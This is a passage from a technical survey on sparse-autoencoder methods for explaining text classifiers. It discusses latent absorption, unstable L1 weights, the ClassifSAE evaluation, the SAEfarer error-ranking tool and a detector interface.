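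Absorption also affects explanations of single decisions. A text may be about a pathogen even if the pathogen latent is missing from its list. If the list includes only an anthrax latent, a reader can't tell whether the classifier responded to anthrax or to the general idea of a pathogen, which that latent's direction also contains. A developer can check for such gaps by collecting texts that should activate a latent but don't, and seeing which other latents fire on them.

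The weights can also mislead when several latents carry nearly the same information, as Härle and colleagues found for private details. An L1 penalty may then give one latent a large weight and the others none, and slightly different training data could change which one gets the weight. So a concept may be relevant even if its latent has zero weight, and the classifier might still work without a latent that has a large weight.

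### Explaining an existing text classifier

A developer who prefers a trained text classifier can still inspect it by running an SAE on its internal activations. The classifier makes the decisions, so its accuracy is unchanged, but there is no exact link between the SAE's latents and the score, because the classifier's later layers process the activations further.

Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a latent with a clear description can have a weak or unexpected effect on a language model's output, and that few latents have a consistent effect across contexts. This is not a problem for an SAE probe, because its head takes the latents directly as input. But if an SAE only explains another classifier, a clear description of an active latent is not enough to show that it influenced the decision.

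Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, test SAE-based explanations of a classifier's decisions in three ways. They replace the classifier's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and count how often the decision stays the same. They set single latents to zero and measure how much the output changes. They also use a separate language model to check whether the sentences that activate a latent have similar meanings.

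The result of the second test depends on which texts the average includes. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of documents, and removing it changes the decision on half of those. Across the whole corpus, removing it changes only 0.5% of decisions, so the latent looks unimportant. For rare hazardous material, the 50% average over the documents where the latent fires is more useful.

Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE, an SAE for this purpose, which they train together with a small head that copies the original classifier's decisions. Across seven fine-tuned language models and four datasets, its latents were more coherent than those of the other methods but ranked second in how strongly they affected the output. An auditor may therefore have to choose between concepts that are easy to understand and concepts that best account for the classifier's behaviour.

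### Tools for inspection

Nobody can read tens of thousands of latents, so an auditor needs help to find the relevant ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks latents by how they relate to a text classifier's errors. In the paper's example, the classifier sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. A user can ask which latents fire most often on science articles that the classifier mistook for business news.

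The same ranking would suit a data filter. If people have checked a sample of decisions, the developer can compute for each latent

$$\frac{\text{harmless documents that the filter flagged and that activate the latent}}{\text{all documents that activate the latent}}.$$

A high value for a latent about laboratory safety would suggest that the filter removes safety guides. The tool also shows how often each latent fires, which helps users avoid reading too much into a latent that fired on only three documents, all of which happened to be errors.

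Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five PhD students who already knew about SAEs. The students generally found the rankings helpful, but the tool showed only a few words around each activation. For some latents with high error rates, they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. They asked to see whole texts, and most also wanted to see all the latents that fire on one text. The researchers collected the students' opinions but did not measure whether the tool helped them find more flaws. They also point out that the rankings show correlation, so a latent that often coincides with errors may not cause those errors.

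The interface that Dugan and colleagues built for their detector takes a single text and highlights the words that activate each influential latent. For each of these latents, it shows the description, the description's score, the contribution to the decision, and how often the latent occurred in human-written and machine-written training texts. These frequencies would make a cue such as the double colons easy to spot. The user can raise the minimum description score and see whether the decision changes when only the better-described latents remain.
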